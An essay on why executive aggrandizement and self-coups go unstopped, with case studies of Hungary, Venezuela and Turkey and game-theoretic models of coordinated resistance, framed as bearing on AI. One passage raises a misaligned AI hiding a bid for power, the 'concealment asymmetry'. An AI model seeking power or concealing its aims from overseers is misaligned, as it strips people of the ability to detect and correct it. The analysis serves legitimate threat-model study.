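# Power grabs in plain sight: why executive aggrandizement and self-coups go unstopped, and what that implies for AI

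## What executive aggrandizement and self-coups are

Democratic backsliding occurs when people in government weaken the institutions that sustain an existing democracy, such as courts, legislatures, election commissions and a free press. Two forms of it begin with an incumbent, the leader or party that already holds executive office. In executive aggrandizement, an elected leader gradually removes the checks on his own power, mostly through legal means. In a self-coup, or autogolpe, a sitting leader suddenly seizes extra powers, usually illegally, for example by closing parliament. The phrase "power grab" covers both.

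Executive aggrandizement and self-coups mostly happen in public. Governments publish their new laws, leaders announce decrees on television, and people can see soldiers outside a parliament. But opponents often fail to stop these power grabs, and political scientists disagree about why.

### Bermeo's six forms of backsliding

Much of the vocabulary comes from Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), which sorted the ways democracies weaken into six forms and examined which had become rarer since the Cold War.

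She found three in decline. Open-ended coups, in which soldiers or other state elites throw out the government without promising to return power, had become much less common, and after 1995 the chance that a democracy would face any coup fell to a thirty-year low. Executive coups, her term for self-coups, had also become rarer. She counted five in the 1990s (Peru, Armenia, Belarus, Zambia and Haiti) and only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. Blatant election-day fraud had declined too, judging by the allegations of Western monitors.

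The other three had persisted or grown. In a promissory coup, the plotters oust an elected government while claiming to defend democracy, and promise early elections. Such coups made up 35 percent of successful coups before 1990 and 85 percent afterwards. The promise was mostly empty. Of the twelve that succeeded in democracies between 1990 and 2012, Bermeo found a substantial improvement in rights after only one, in Lesotho. In strategic electoral manipulation, incumbents bias the election in their own favor long before polling day. They keep rivals off the ballot, pack the election commission or deny opponents airtime, and they rarely break the law obviously.

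Bermeo defines executive aggrandizement, the last of the six, as a process in which every change either goes to some kind of vote or is legally decreed by a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as the people's will. Ecuador under Rafael Correa is one of her examples. In 2007, 82 percent of voters backed his plan for an assembly to write a new constitution. The assembly then sent the sitting Congress into permanent recess and took over its law-making, and 64 percent of voters approved the new constitution in 2008. Correa's party won 73 percent of the seats in 2013, and in December 2015 the legislature voted to abolish presidential term limits. His supporters had reasons to back him, since poverty fell sharply in the same years and corruption had already discredited many of the parties he displaced.

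Riedl, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*, have since used fifteen country studies to divide aggrandizement into three routes. The most common is legislative capture, in which a disciplined ruling party passes the leader's changes as ordinary laws or constitutional amendments. A leader without such a party may put the changes to a referendum instead, which they call plebiscitary override. Correa's first moves fit this route well. In the third route, the leader shuts down or bypasses the other branches, and aggrandizement starts to become a self-coup. They add a fourth pathway, elite collusion, in which rival oligarchs take turns in power and no single leader has to dominate.

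Part of Bermeo's account is now out of date. *Unwelcome Change* (Waldner and Lust 2018) described military coups and self-coups as in overall decline since 1990. Africa then had what *African Coups and the Limits of Electoralism* (Harsch 2025) calls an "unexpected string of military coups". Self-coups have come back as well. Writing in Asia Times in December 2024, the political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright count 46 attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945, a third of them in the previous ten years. Definitions may explain part of the gap between their count and Bermeo's. Bermeo counts an executive coup only if the leader suspends the constitution outright, which only about one in five of the leaders on Chin and Wright's list did. Their list also includes leaders who tried to overturn an election they had lost.

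Scholars also disagree about whether democracy is declining worldwide. V-Dem, an institute at the University of Gothenburg, scores countries largely by surveying experts on each one. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries becoming less democratic in 2025 and 18 becoming more so, compared with a peak of 50 decliners in 2021. The world average has fallen to its 1978 level if countries are weighted by population, but only to its 1995 level if they are counted equally. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng object to the reliance on experts. They found little sign of a global decline on indicators that need little judgment, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and suggested that pessimism about the world had influenced the experts' scores. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024) replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues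 in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that the answer depends on how one defines and measures democracy. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, then tested for this influence by asking a random half of 334 V-Dem experts about democracy worldwide before asking about their own country. The order of the questions shifted views of the country's trend by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, too little to distinguish from chance, though it made the experts more pessimistic about their local restaurants by 0.08. That counts against a simple effect of mood on the scores, but one extra question can hardly add much for people who have been reading about global decline for years, and V-Dem published the test itself. Little and Meng accept that particular countries, such as Hungary and Venezuela, have backslid, so whichever side is right about the global average,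 we still need to explain why a given power grab goes unstopped.

### Telling the two apart

*Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) lists 147 self-coups by elected and unelected leaders between 1950 and 2022. It distinguishes them from gradual takeovers because self-coups are sudden and illegal, and the leader takes part in them directly.

Self-coups and executive aggrandizement can differ greatly in speed. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at about 10:30 pm on 3 December 2024, the National Assembly voted against it just after 1 am, and by about 4:30 am he had announced its withdrawal, according to the timeline in *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*. Correa's changes in Ecuador took eight years. But speed alone doesn't reliably distinguish the two. Nord and colleagues classify the concentration of power in the US presidency during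 2025 as executive aggrandizement, but find that American democracy declined about as fast that year as democracy in some countries did after a coup. Other countries in the current wave typically took about a decade to decline as far.

Legality matters more in deciding what counts as a self-coup. Chin and Wright declined to use the term when Bolivia's legislature extended presidential term limits for Evo Morales and the courts approved, because the procedure was constitutional, regardless of the damage to democracy. They did classify Tunisian president Kais Saied's dismissal of parliament in 2021 as a self-coup. The legal line is sometimes blurry. Ecuador's Congress also lost its powers, but an elected assembly backed by a referendum took them away. And a leader who has already packed the constitutional court can get it to rule almost anything lawful. Goldsmith concedes that self-coups overlap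 with "incremental quasi-legal steps" and that scholars disagree about the boundary.

Power grabs also differ in clarity, meaning how easy they are to recognize as attacks on democracy. Troops at the doors of a parliament are easy to recognize, but a new rule for licensing parties is harder to judge because healthy democracies also rewrite their laws on elections, media and associations all the time. Bermeo points out that it is often hard to prove that a particular change has a bad purpose. She adds that gradual declines tend to lack a single event that would prompt a call to action.

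### Five conditions for stopping a power grab

Opponents often fail to stop these power grabs. Of the 44 countries V-Dem lists as declining, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those no longer are. The list leaves out countries that have since reversed their decline, such as Poland and Brazil, so it overstates how often opponents fail. Chin and Wright estimate that more than four in five self-coups by elected leaders succeed, compared with about half of ordinary coups.

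For opponents to stop a power grab of either kind, five things have to hold:

1. People see the act.
2. They recognise it as a threat to democracy.
3. Enough of them want to stop it.
4. Each expects enough others to act.
5. The means to stop it still exist.

Detection means seeing the act and recognising it as a threat. Coordination means acting together when each person will act only if she expects enough others to do the same. Which people must act depends on the case. A handful of judges can block a decree, while a general strike needs a large part of the workforce.

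People can fail to recognize a power grab even when every document is public. Riedl and colleagues observe that the early moves in legislative capture may be changes to party bylaws or parliamentary procedure, or omnibus bills that bury a harmful clause among useful ones. The incumbent also counters that the real danger is communism, immigration or the oligarchy, and that he needs more power to meet it. Some incumbents are closet autocrats, who want power for its own sake but behave like leaders who only want to pass policy, and outsiders may be unable to tell the two apart for years.

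People may see the threat clearly and still not mind it. Bermeo argues that aggrandizement happens precisely where a majority in favour of it is already forming. The judges and journalists who object first are easy to dismiss as special interests or as servants of a discredited old order.

People lose the means to resist as the incumbent gains power. Hern and Jacob, in *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?*, collected 105 elections from 1995 to 2024 in which an incumbent or ruling party that was eroding democracy sought another term. The incumbent side lost 22 of 54 elections (41 percent) where the country was still a democracy, but only 8 of 51 (16 percent) where it had become an autocracy. Delay may not explain the whole difference, because countries whose opposition was weak from the start are also more likely to become autocracies. But the pattern fits the idea that elections,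 voters' main means of resistance, become less effective with delay.

A power grab can succeed if any one of the five conditions is missing, and the conditions affect each other. A captured court, for example, removes one means of resistance and gives would-be protesters a reason to doubt that anyone else will take the risk. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard and Kaufman 2021) draws three mechanisms from sixteen cases, and they bear on different conditions. Polarization affects how many people want to stop the leader, the leader's control of the legislature removes a means of doing so, and the step-by-step character of the abuses divides and disorients the opposition. The main rival explanations of why power grabs go unstopped differ over which condition usually fails. Some scholars blame a failure to coordinate, others blame the difficulty of reading the leader's aim, and others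 argue that enough people see what is happening and accept it.

### Common knowledge

Coordination depends on common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is easy to confuse with everyone simply knowing the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone knows. Then one student says aloud that the instructor told him so. Nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but his lateness is now common knowledge.

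Suppose all the students want to go out for coffee, but none wants to be the only one who leaves. Before the remark, a student who believes the others expect the lecture to start on time will stay in her seat. After it, she can expect that the others feel free to go and that they expect the same of her. The students can now leave together, even though they want coffee no more than they did before.

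In politics, the equivalent of the spoken remark is a public signal, an event that everyone sees and knows the others have seen, such as a cancelled election. A large demonstration is another example. In the Next Big Idea Club's *From Game Theory to Gossip*, the psychologist Steven Pinker says autocrats fear protests because each protester can see the others and can see that they see one another too. A self-coup is often a public signal by its nature, but a series of small legal changes may not be, even if each citizen has privately noticed every one. Common knowledge doesn't guarantee resistance. People can all know that the leader has closed parliament, and know that the others know it, but still approve or have no court or army unit willing to act.

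Human incumbents often succeed in grabbing power while hiding very little. This raises the question of how much concealment would help a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Some people who worry about misaligned AI think it could hide a bid for power in ways that human power-seekers cannot, which we call the concealment asymmetry.

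## Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey step by step

Hungary under Viktor Orbán, Venezuela under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro, and Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan are among the most closely studied cases of executive aggrandizement. In all three, the leaders expanded their power mostly through published laws, referendums and court rulings, and critics objected publicly from early on.

Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey aren't typical cases. In *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?*, Cleary and Öztürk argue that scholars concentrate on countries like Turkey and Venezuela, where the incumbent won, and so overestimate how often aggrandizement destroys a democracy. They call that outcome incumbent takeover, and count it only when the leader has built his power into institutions, for example through an undemocratic constitution or the end of term limits, or when he controls the state so thoroughly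 that he can jail opposition politicians and annul elections he dislikes.

### Hungary, 2010 to 2022

In April 2010 Orbán's Fidesz party and a small Christian Democratic ally won 53 percent of the list vote. The electoral system, which favored the largest party, gave them 263 of 386 seats, just over two-thirds. Hungary's parliament has a single chamber, and two-thirds of its members could change any part of the constitution.

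Fidesz had not campaigned on a new constitution, but Orbán had been fairly open about wanting to stay in power. In 2009 he told supporters that seizing and holding control took money, ideology and votes (Szelényi 2026, *Orbán Is Gone, but His State Machine Remains*). Two months before the election, a magazine printed a speech in which he said he hoped one large party would dominate politics for the next fifteen to twenty years.

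The new majority started with the Constitutional Court. Until July 2010 each party in parliament had an equal say in nominating its judges. An amendment that month let Fidesz nominate judges on its own. In October the court struck down a retroactive 98 percent tax on severance pay, and in November parliament took away most of the court's power to review tax and budget laws. In June 2011 parliament enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15, and Fidesz filled the new seats.

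The media laws drew the first warning from abroad. In June 2010 Dunja Mijatović, the media freedom representative of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), urged the government to halt its media bills, which she feared would curb the independence of the press. Parliament passed the main one that December by 256 votes to 87. The law created a media council that could fine broadcasters and newspapers, and parliament gave all five seats to Fidesz nominees for nine years. The public broadcaster suspended the radio presenter Attila Mong after he protested with a minute's silence on air. On 3 January 2011 the newspaper Népszabadság announced on its front page, in every official language of the European Union, that press freedom in Hungary had ended. The government replied that each provision had a counterpart in some other member state.

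Fidesz members introduced a new constitution in March 2011 and parliament adopted it five weeks later, on 18 April, by 262 votes to 44. The Socialists and the green party LMP boycotted the proceedings, the far-right Jobbik voted against, and the government held no referendum. In June the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, criticized the haste and the number of policies that future parliaments could change only by a two-thirds vote. Orbán told an Austrian newspaper the same month that he wanted to tie the hands of the next ten governments.

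The constitution took effect in January 2012, along with laws that cut the retirement age of judges from 70 to 62. About a tenth of judges had to leave. András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, had criticized the plan. He lost his post three and a half years early because the new rules required five years of experience as a judge in Hungary, and his 17 years on the European Court of Human Rights did not count. The EU's highest court ruled in November 2012 that the lower retirement age broke EU law, but by then the government had filled most of the vacancies.

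An election law passed in December 2011 reduced parliament to 199 seats, abolished the second round of voting and set district boundaries in a statute that only a two-thirds majority could amend. In 2014 Fidesz won 45 percent of the list vote and 133 seats, again a two-thirds majority. OSCE observers reported that Fidesz had an undue advantage from campaign rules, biased media coverage and the blurring of party and state.

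Parliament took the last big constitutional step on 11 March 2013, when it passed the Fourth Amendment by 265 votes to 11. The amendment wrote into the constitution several measures that the Constitutional Court had rejected, voided the court's rulings from before 2012 and barred it from reviewing the substance of later amendments. László Sólyom, a conservative former president of both Hungary and the court, called it the end of the separation of powers. Szelényi likewise says the democratic constitutional order collapsed within three years of the 2010 election.

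After that, Fidesz mainly extended its control of the media. It lost its two-thirds majority in by-elections in 2015, but it had already changed the rules it most needed to change. The newspaper Népszabadság closed in October 2016, and its publisher soon passed to a company close to Orbán's friend Lőrinc Mészáros. In November 2018 pro-government owners donated more than 400 outlets to a single foundation, and a government decree exempted the merger from competition review. Fidesz regained its two-thirds majority in 2018, and in 2022 it won 54 percent of the vote, beating a joint opposition list.

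Media ownership was the least transparent part of this history. Fidesz said the closure of Népszabadság was a business decision, and Orbán denied any part in Mészáros's rapid enrichment. Almost nothing about the constitutional changes was hidden except their combined effect.

By the time of the first warnings, nobody inside Hungary could outvote Fidesz. The Constitutional Court still had a majority of judges from before 2010 and ruled against the government several times, but parliament could overrule it by amending the constitution. The president could send bills back, but in June 2010 parliament had elected a Fidesz loyalist, Pál Schmitt, to that office. The European Union had more leverage because it paid Hungary billions of euros a year. It sued over individual laws from 2012, but froze large sums over the rule of law only in December 2022. Hungary still could not access about €16 billion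 in June 2026, according to Szelényi, two months after Orbán lost power in an election.

### Venezuela, 1999 to 2026

Chávez, a former army officer who had led a failed coup in 1992, won the presidency in December 1998 with 56 percent of the vote. He lacked a majority in Congress, so, as Riedl and colleagues describe it, he bypassed it through a new constitutional assembly, which he had promised throughout his campaign. The 1961 constitution did not provide for such an assembly, but the Supreme Court ruled in January 1999 that the president could ask voters whether they wanted one. Chávez signed the decree calling the referendum on the day he took office. In April, 88 percent voted yes, on a turnout of less than 40 percent.

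In July his allies won more than 90% of the assembly's 131 seats on a much smaller share of the vote, because the electoral rules were not designed to allocate seats in proportion to votes. The assembly had a mandate to draft a constitution. In August it also declared an emergency in the judiciary, gave itself power to dismiss judges and restricted the work of Congress. A divided Supreme Court accepted the judicial emergency. The court's president, Cecilia Sosa, resigned on 24 August, saying that the court had committed suicide to avoid being murdered.

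In December 1999, 72 percent of voters approved the new constitution, though fewer than half of the electorate voted. It lengthened the presidential term from five years to six and allowed one immediate re-election. Allan Brewer-Carías, a constitutional lawyer and one of the few opposition members of the assembly, had campaigned for a no vote, arguing that it prepared the way for authoritarian rule. The assembly then dissolved Congress and the Supreme Court and appointed temporary replacements.

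In April 2002 officers and business leaders removed Chávez in a coup that lasted two days, and a strike that began that December shut down much of the oil industry for two months. He survived both, and won a recall referendum in August 2004 with 59 percent of the vote. Cleary and Öztürk argue that the opposition's aggressive tactics made the breakdown worse in Venezuela, as in Turkey. But the assembly acted against the courts and Congress almost three years before the coup, so such tactics can't explain how the process began.

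The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, part of the Organization of American States, criticized Venezuela's weak judicial independence in a December 2003 report. The following May, Chávez's narrow majority in the new National Assembly passed a law that enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 and let a simple majority appoint them. Human Rights Watch protested in June that the law would allow the government to pack the court. In December the Assembly named 17 new judges, enough for a majority. A year later the main opposition parties boycotted the legislative election, and Chávez's allies took all 167 seats. Riedl and colleagues count boycotts in Venezuela among the opposition's mistakes, because elections had remained one of the few places to resist.

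Chávez next tried to remove the limit on his re-election. In December 2007 he put a long list of constitutional reforms, including this one, to a referendum and lost, 51 percent to 49. Students had led much of the campaign against him, and his former defense minister, Raúl Baduel, had called the plan a coup. The constitution did not allow a president to submit a rejected reform twice in the same term, but by then the courts could not stop the government from trying again. It relabeled the part about term limits an amendment, extended it to all elected offices and won a second referendum on 15 February 2009 with 55 percent.

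Maduro succeeded Chávez in 2013 and lost control of the National Assembly in December 2015, when the opposition won 112 of its 167 seats. The outgoing Assembly hurriedly appointed 13 supreme court judges. The court then suspended several opposition deputies, declared the new Assembly in contempt and annulled its laws. In March 2017 the judges announced that they would legislate in its place. Luisa Ortega Díaz, the attorney general and until then a government loyalist, called this a rupture of the constitutional order, and the court partly reversed its decision.

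On 1 May Maduro called a new constituent assembly by decree, without the preliminary referendum that Chávez had held. The opposition boycotted the vote on 30 July. Officials announced a turnout of 8.1 million, but Smartmatic, the company that ran the voting machines, said the figure was off by at least a million. Twelve governments in the Americas refused to recognize the assembly, which took over law-making in August.

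Concealment mattered more late in the Venezuelan case than early on. Chávez took over the courts and Congress in 1999 in televised sessions, although he had told an interviewer the day before his election that he would hand over power within five years. Maduro falsified election results. After the July 2024 presidential election, the electoral council declared him the winner but never published results by polling station, while the opposition posted tally sheets that showed its candidate, Edmundo González, far ahead.

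The Supreme Court had the best chance to block the process, first in January 1999 and again that August. The opposition still had a majority in Congress in August, but Congress had little public standing. Voters stopped Chávez in 2007, though only for fourteen months.

The United States toppled Maduro, according to La República's *El líder venezolano se compromete a celebrar elecciones mientras Machado ejerce presión* (2026), and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president in January 2026 after his capture in Caracas. In late October, Rodríguez promised to hold every election the constitution requires, under a renewed electoral authority, but gave no date, according to CNN Chile's *Elecciones en Venezuela* (2026). González and the opposition leader María Corina Machado want a presidential election in 2027. RTVE's *EE.UU. busca que Delcy Rodríguez deje vacante la presidencia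 en 2027* (2026) reports that Machado has returned to Venezuela and said she is willing to negotiate, and that Rodríguez called her return a "show".

The American plan relies on the same institutions that Chávez and Maduro captured. The Venezuelan authorities are to replace the members of the supreme court and the electoral council. Rodríguez would then declare the presidency vacant and open a six-month period for calling elections. Her government and part of the opposition had begun talks by September, according to La República's *Parlamento venezolano amplia comité para escoger magistrados del Tribunal Supremo* (2026). Eljuri's *Publican lista de candidatos a altos cargos del TSJ* (2026) reports that the authorities published the candidates for the court on 20 November and allowed objections until 5 December. When asked whether she would run for president, Rodríguez said she didn't know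 (Mann, *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open*, 2026).

Cleary and Öztürk list foreign intervention among the irregular ways an aggrandizing leader can lose office, and find that irregular removals rarely improve democracy. Their cases concern leaders who fell while still consolidating power, so the finding may not apply to a regime as entrenched as Maduro's. But eleven months after his capture, Venezuela still has an unelected president from his government and no election date.

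### Turkey, 2010 to 2026

Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party (AKP) had governed for eight years before it made its first major change to the courts. Secularist judges and generals had opposed it throughout, and in 2008 the Constitutional Court came within one vote of closing it down. Many liberals therefore saw the judiciary as an obstacle to democracy rather than a safeguard.

In May 2010 the AKP passed a package of constitutional amendments through parliament with 336 of 550 votes, enough to send it to a referendum but not to enact it directly. The package strengthened some individual rights, but it also enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 17 and the board that appoints and disciplines judges from 7 members to 22. The Republican People's Party (CHP), the main opposition, warned that the government would take over the judiciary. The European Commission called the package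 a step in the right direction, and some liberals campaigned for it under the slogan "not enough, but yes". Voters approved the package with 58 percent on 12 September, the thirtieth anniversary of a military coup.

For a time, the main beneficiaries were the preacher Fethullah Gülen's followers, who were then allied with Erdoğan and had built a discreet network in the police and courts. The alliance broke openly in December 2013, when prosecutors began a corruption investigation into people close to the government. Parliament responded in February 2014 with a law giving the justice minister more control over the judges' board, although the European Commission had publicly objected to the bill in January. The Constitutional Court could still block the government, and in April it struck down much of the law.

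In August 2014 Erdoğan won the first direct presidential election with 52 percent of the vote and openly sought a constitution that would give the office executive power. The AKP lost its majority in June 2015. The other three parties together had 292 of the 550 seats but could not agree on a government, partly because the nationalist MHP would not cooperate with the pro-Kurdish HDP. Erdoğan called a second election for November, and the AKP regained its majority amid renewed fighting with Kurdish militants.

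In May 2016, 376 members of parliament voted to lift the immunity of colleagues who faced criminal investigations, most prominently those in the HDP. The CHP leader, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, said the change violated the constitution and that his party would vote for it anyway. Police arrested the HDP's two leaders that November.

By then Turkey was under a state of emergency. On 15 July 2016 soldiers attempted a coup in which about 250 people died, not counting the plotters. The government blamed Gülen's followers. It suspended more than 2,700 judges the next day and declared an emergency on 20 July, which parliament approved by 346 votes to 115. The emergency lasted two years, during which the government dismissed more than 125,000 public employees by decree. The Constitutional Court ruled in October 2016 that it had no authority to review those decrees. In December the Venice Commission criticized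 the mass dismissals for lacking individual evidence.

Parliament passed the presidential constitution in January 2017 with 339 votes. The AKP alone had too few seats to reach the required 330, so the MHP's leader, Devlet Bahçeli, could have stopped it by withholding his party's support. The amendments abolished the office of prime minister, let the president issue decrees and head a party, and gave him more influence over appointing judges. In March the Venice Commission called them "a dangerous step backwards" for Turkish constitutional democracy. Voters approved them on 16 April by 51 percent to 49, while the state of emergency was still in force. During the count the election board decided to accept ballots without an official stamp, and later rejected the CHP's demand to annul the result.

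Opposition candidates could still win cities. Ekrem İmamoğlu of the CHP won the Istanbul mayoral election in 2019, and when the election board annulled the result, he won the rerun by a much larger margin. On 18 March 2025 Istanbul University revoked his degree, which he needed to run for president, and the next day police detained him in a corruption investigation. A court jailed him on 23 March, as the CHP was choosing him as its presidential candidate. Large crowds protested, and the government denied any influence over the courts.

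İmamoğlu is still in jail. On 18 November 2026 a court sentenced him to a further two years and one month and banned him from politics in a case over the CHP's 2023 leadership election. Prosecutors said that he and others had offered delegates inducements to vote for Özgür Özel, which the defendants deny, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Court hands prison term, political ban on İmamoğlu over CHP 2023 congress*. He is appealing against two earlier bans, and since March 2026 he has also been on trial with more than 400 others over alleged corruption in the city government, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkish court hands new sentence and political ban to jailed Istanbul mayor* (2026).

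The courts have also intervened in the opposition party. In May 2026 a court declared Özel's 2023 election invalid, which restored Kılıçdaroğlu as CHP leader. By July his administration had dismissed 33 provincial chairmen, and more than 800 delegates had signed a petition for a new leadership vote, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ousted CHP leader renews call for early national polls*. Özel left the CHP with 90 members of parliament and founded the New Party, now the largest opposition group there.

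Erdoğan wants a new constitution. In a speech to parliament on 1 October, he argued that the current one still bears the mark of the 1980 coup, much as his party argued in 2010. Hürriyet Daily News' *Erdoğan pushes for new charter as parliament reopens* notes that adopting a new one without a referendum takes 400 of 600 votes, more than his alliance has. His chief legal adviser, Mehmet Uçum, has said a referendum is necessary anyway. *CHP Erken Seçim için, DEM Yeni Anayasa İçin Hazır* (Baydar, 2026) reports that Uçum expects an election in March or April 2028, with Erdoğan standing for the last time. The timing matters because a president in his second term may run again only if parliament calls the election early, which takes 360 votes.

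Turkey's referendums and decrees appeared in the official gazette, but its record includes one important deception from the early years. Between 2010 and 2012 prosecutors tried hundreds of officers for an alleged coup plot called Sledgehammer, and the convictions removed many of the government's opponents from the army. Experts for the defense showed that digital files supposedly from 2003 used fonts released years later. A court acquitted all 236 defendants in a retrial in 2015. The government and the Gülenists have since blamed each other.

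### How long the warnings came before entrenchment

The table gives an early, clear warning from inside and outside each country, and a date by which the leader had entrenched his power.

| | Warning at home | Warning from abroad | Entrenchment | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | December 2010, journalists | June 2010, OSCE media representative | March 2013, Fourth Amendment | Just over two years from the domestic warning, almost three from the foreign one |
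| Venezuela | August 1999, president of the Supreme Court | December 2003, Inter-American Commission | February 2009, end of term limits | Nine and a half years from the domestic warning, five from the foreign one |
| Turkey | Spring 2010, CHP | January 2014, European Commission | April 2017, presidential constitution | Seven years from the domestic warning, three from the foreign one |

The entrenchment dates are debatable. Someone who thinks Venezuela remained competitive until Maduro stripped the legislature of its powers would choose 2017, which doubles the interval between Sosa's resignation and entrenchment to eighteen years. Hungary is even harder to date. V-Dem stopped classifying it as a democracy only in its 2020 report, and Cleary and Öztürk's definitions count a country where the incumbent eventually loses a normal election as a case of democratic survival. By those definitions,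 Orbán severely weakened Hungarian democracy but never completed a takeover.

Hungarians had the least time to react because Orbán held two-thirds of parliament from the start. Chávez began without a majority in Congress, and Erdoğan repeatedly needed voters or another party to change the constitution. Outsiders objected sooner in Hungary, an EU member, than in Turkey, where European officials endorsed the first big change to the courts.

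The warning dates were picked with hindsight. Opposition parties everywhere accuse governments of planning a dictatorship, and many of those governments later leave office peacefully. In Turkey, hundreds of thousands of people had marched against the AKP in 2007, but mostly because they feared for secularism. A citizen who heard the CHP's warning in 2010 had to weigh it against those earlier alarms and the European Commission's approval.

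## The view that opponents see the threat but cannot coordinate

Judges, journalists and opposition parties in Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey warned publicly about what was happening, in most cases years before the leader had entrenched himself. One explanation for why so little followed is that opponents who saw the threat could not coordinate to stop it. Someone who resists alone may lose her job or go to prison without changing anything, so each opponent waits for the others to move. If that is right, an incumbent only has to keep his opponents from acting at the same time, which he can do without hiding his actions or winning anyone over.

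The argument comes mostly from game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its central term is equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. A game can have several equilibria, and people can get stuck in one that is bad for nearly all of them.

### One ruler and two groups

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defense of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. In its model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens to stay in power. He can violate the rights of one group, both or neither. The groups then decide, at the same time, whether to challenge him. A group loses something by challenging him, and the challenge works only if both groups join.

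A ruler who abuses both groups gives both a reason to fight back, so he does better by abusing one and sharing the proceeds with the other. The economists Cason and Mui (2012) model this in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*. When the ruler attacks, the victim loses 6. Of that, the ruler keeps 2, the other group gets 1, and the remaining 3 is wasted. The favored group would take a loss by challenging him, and would also lose its 1 if the challenge worked, so it stays quiet. The victim expects this and stays quiet too. If the players meet only once and care only about their own payoffs, there is no equilibrium in which the ruler leaves both groups alone.

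Weingast's solution depends on the game being repeated. Each group defends the other because it expects that, if it doesn't, nobody will defend it next time and the ruler will then abuse both. With Cason and Mui's numbers, this deters the ruler as long as everyone values the next round at more than a quarter of the current one. But the repeated game also has an equilibrium in which the ruler exploits the same group forever while the other looks on. The groups' expectations of each other determine which equilibrium a country ends up in.

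A constitution can help by specifying in advance which acts both groups should treat as violations. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, place the 1997 game among theories in which law coordinates people's beliefs about how others will react. In their own account, law does this only if its rules are public, clear and stable. That suggests one reason why leaders who aggrandize their power spend so much effort on constitutions. When Fidesz wrote into the constitution measures that the Constitutional Court had rejected, it also changed the standard Hungarians might have used to agree that it had broken the rules.

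Turkey came close to the pattern in Weingast's game. In 2016 the CHP's leader backed the lifting of parliamentary immunity, which mostly hurt the pro-Kurdish HDP. Less than nine years later a court jailed the CHP's own presidential candidate. But the CHP received no share of any proceeds, and it may have feared its own voters, many of whom disliked the HDP, more than it feared the government.

### Why a whole country can stay passive

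*Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006) extends Weingast's game from two groups to n citizens. In each period the ruler divides revenue v, giving each citizen some share and keeping the rest. The citizens see the division and decide simultaneously whether to protest. Protesting costs a citizen c whether or not it succeeds. If at least k citizens protest, where k is 2 or more, the ruler loses power and gets nothing from then on.

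Suppose a citizen expects nobody else to protest. If she protested alone, she would lose c and the ruler would stay in place, so she stays home. Everyone else reasons the same way, and the ruler can predict this, so he keeps all of v. This is an equilibrium no matter how badly the ruler behaves, even though every citizen sees exactly what he has given to everyone, and it doesn't depend on anyone approving of him.

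A better equilibrium can exist in the same game. Say that the citizens expect an equal share x each, and that all of them protest if the ruler gives anyone less. If they ever fail to do so, everyone expects passivity from then on. Players count a payoff in the next period as worth δ times the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1. The ruler can take everything once, which gets him v, or keep v − nx in every period, which is worth (v − nx)/(1 − δ). He keeps to the bargain if

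nx ≤ δv.

A citizen who joins the protest pays c now and gets x in every later period, which is worth δx/(1 − δ) today. She is willing to join if

x ≥ c(1 − δ)/δ.

If δ is 0.9, for example, the citizens can keep up to 90 percent of the revenue, and each will protest as long as her share per period is at least a ninth of the cost of protesting. The second condition implies, as Fearon notes, that people who got very little under the old arrangement will not protest to restore it. Many Venezuelans in 1999 and Ecuadorians in 2007 had a low opinion of the congresses that their presidents pushed aside, so they may have been in this position.

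The better equilibrium is fragile in a large country. Each citizen turns out because they think the arrangement will collapse if they don't, but Fearon concedes that nobody would notice one absence among millions. He suggests that the "citizens" in the model could be organized groups, such as unions or branches of government, whose absence others would notice. He also points out that protesting usually gets safer as the crowd grows and may even become fun, as in Ukraine's Orange Revolution.

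### Private information and the election calendar

Fearon then drops the assumption that every citizen sees everything, and lets each see only her own share. This is more realistic if the ruler acts through thousands of taxes, contracts and appointments. He can now cheat one person at a time, because only the victim knows and one person's protest can't remove the ruler. Fearon proves that if citizens react only to what they have just received, and nobody protests in normal times, the ruler ends up giving everyone nothing.

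In principle, the citizens could agree that everyone will join as soon as anyone protests. A single aggrieved person would then set off a revolution. Fearon considers this implausible in a large population, where the police can quietly remove one protester before anyone hears of it. If others can see a protest only when more than one person takes part, the only peaceful equilibrium is again one in which the ruler takes everything.

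Elections solve the coordination problem because election dates are public. Citizens may disagree about how well the ruler has governed, but they all know when he has to hold a vote, and if he cancels it, they all find out together. They can therefore threaten to rebel over a cancelled election even though they couldn't coordinate a rebellion over bad government. Voting also pools what citizens know privately, because those whom the ruler has cheated vote against him and the count shows how many there are. If he loses and refuses to leave, everyone can see that too.

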